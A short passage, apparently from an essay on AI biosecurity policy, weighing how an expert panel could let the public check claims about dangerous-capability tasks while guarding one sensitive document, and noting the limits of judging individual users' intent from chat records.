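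Readers would have to trust the panel on whether the tasks resemble the real work, but they could check nearly everything else themselves. The remaining hazard would be a single document, which five outsiders would read. It would need strong protection because it would identify the hardest steps.

This arrangement can't settle suspicions about particular people, such as the scientists in Anthropic's five cases, because no trial can show what they intended. A panel with security clearance could compare Anthropic's chat records with the background evidence that Koblentz would want. But the public would have to take much more of the panel's verdict on trust, because no outsider could repeat the investigation.
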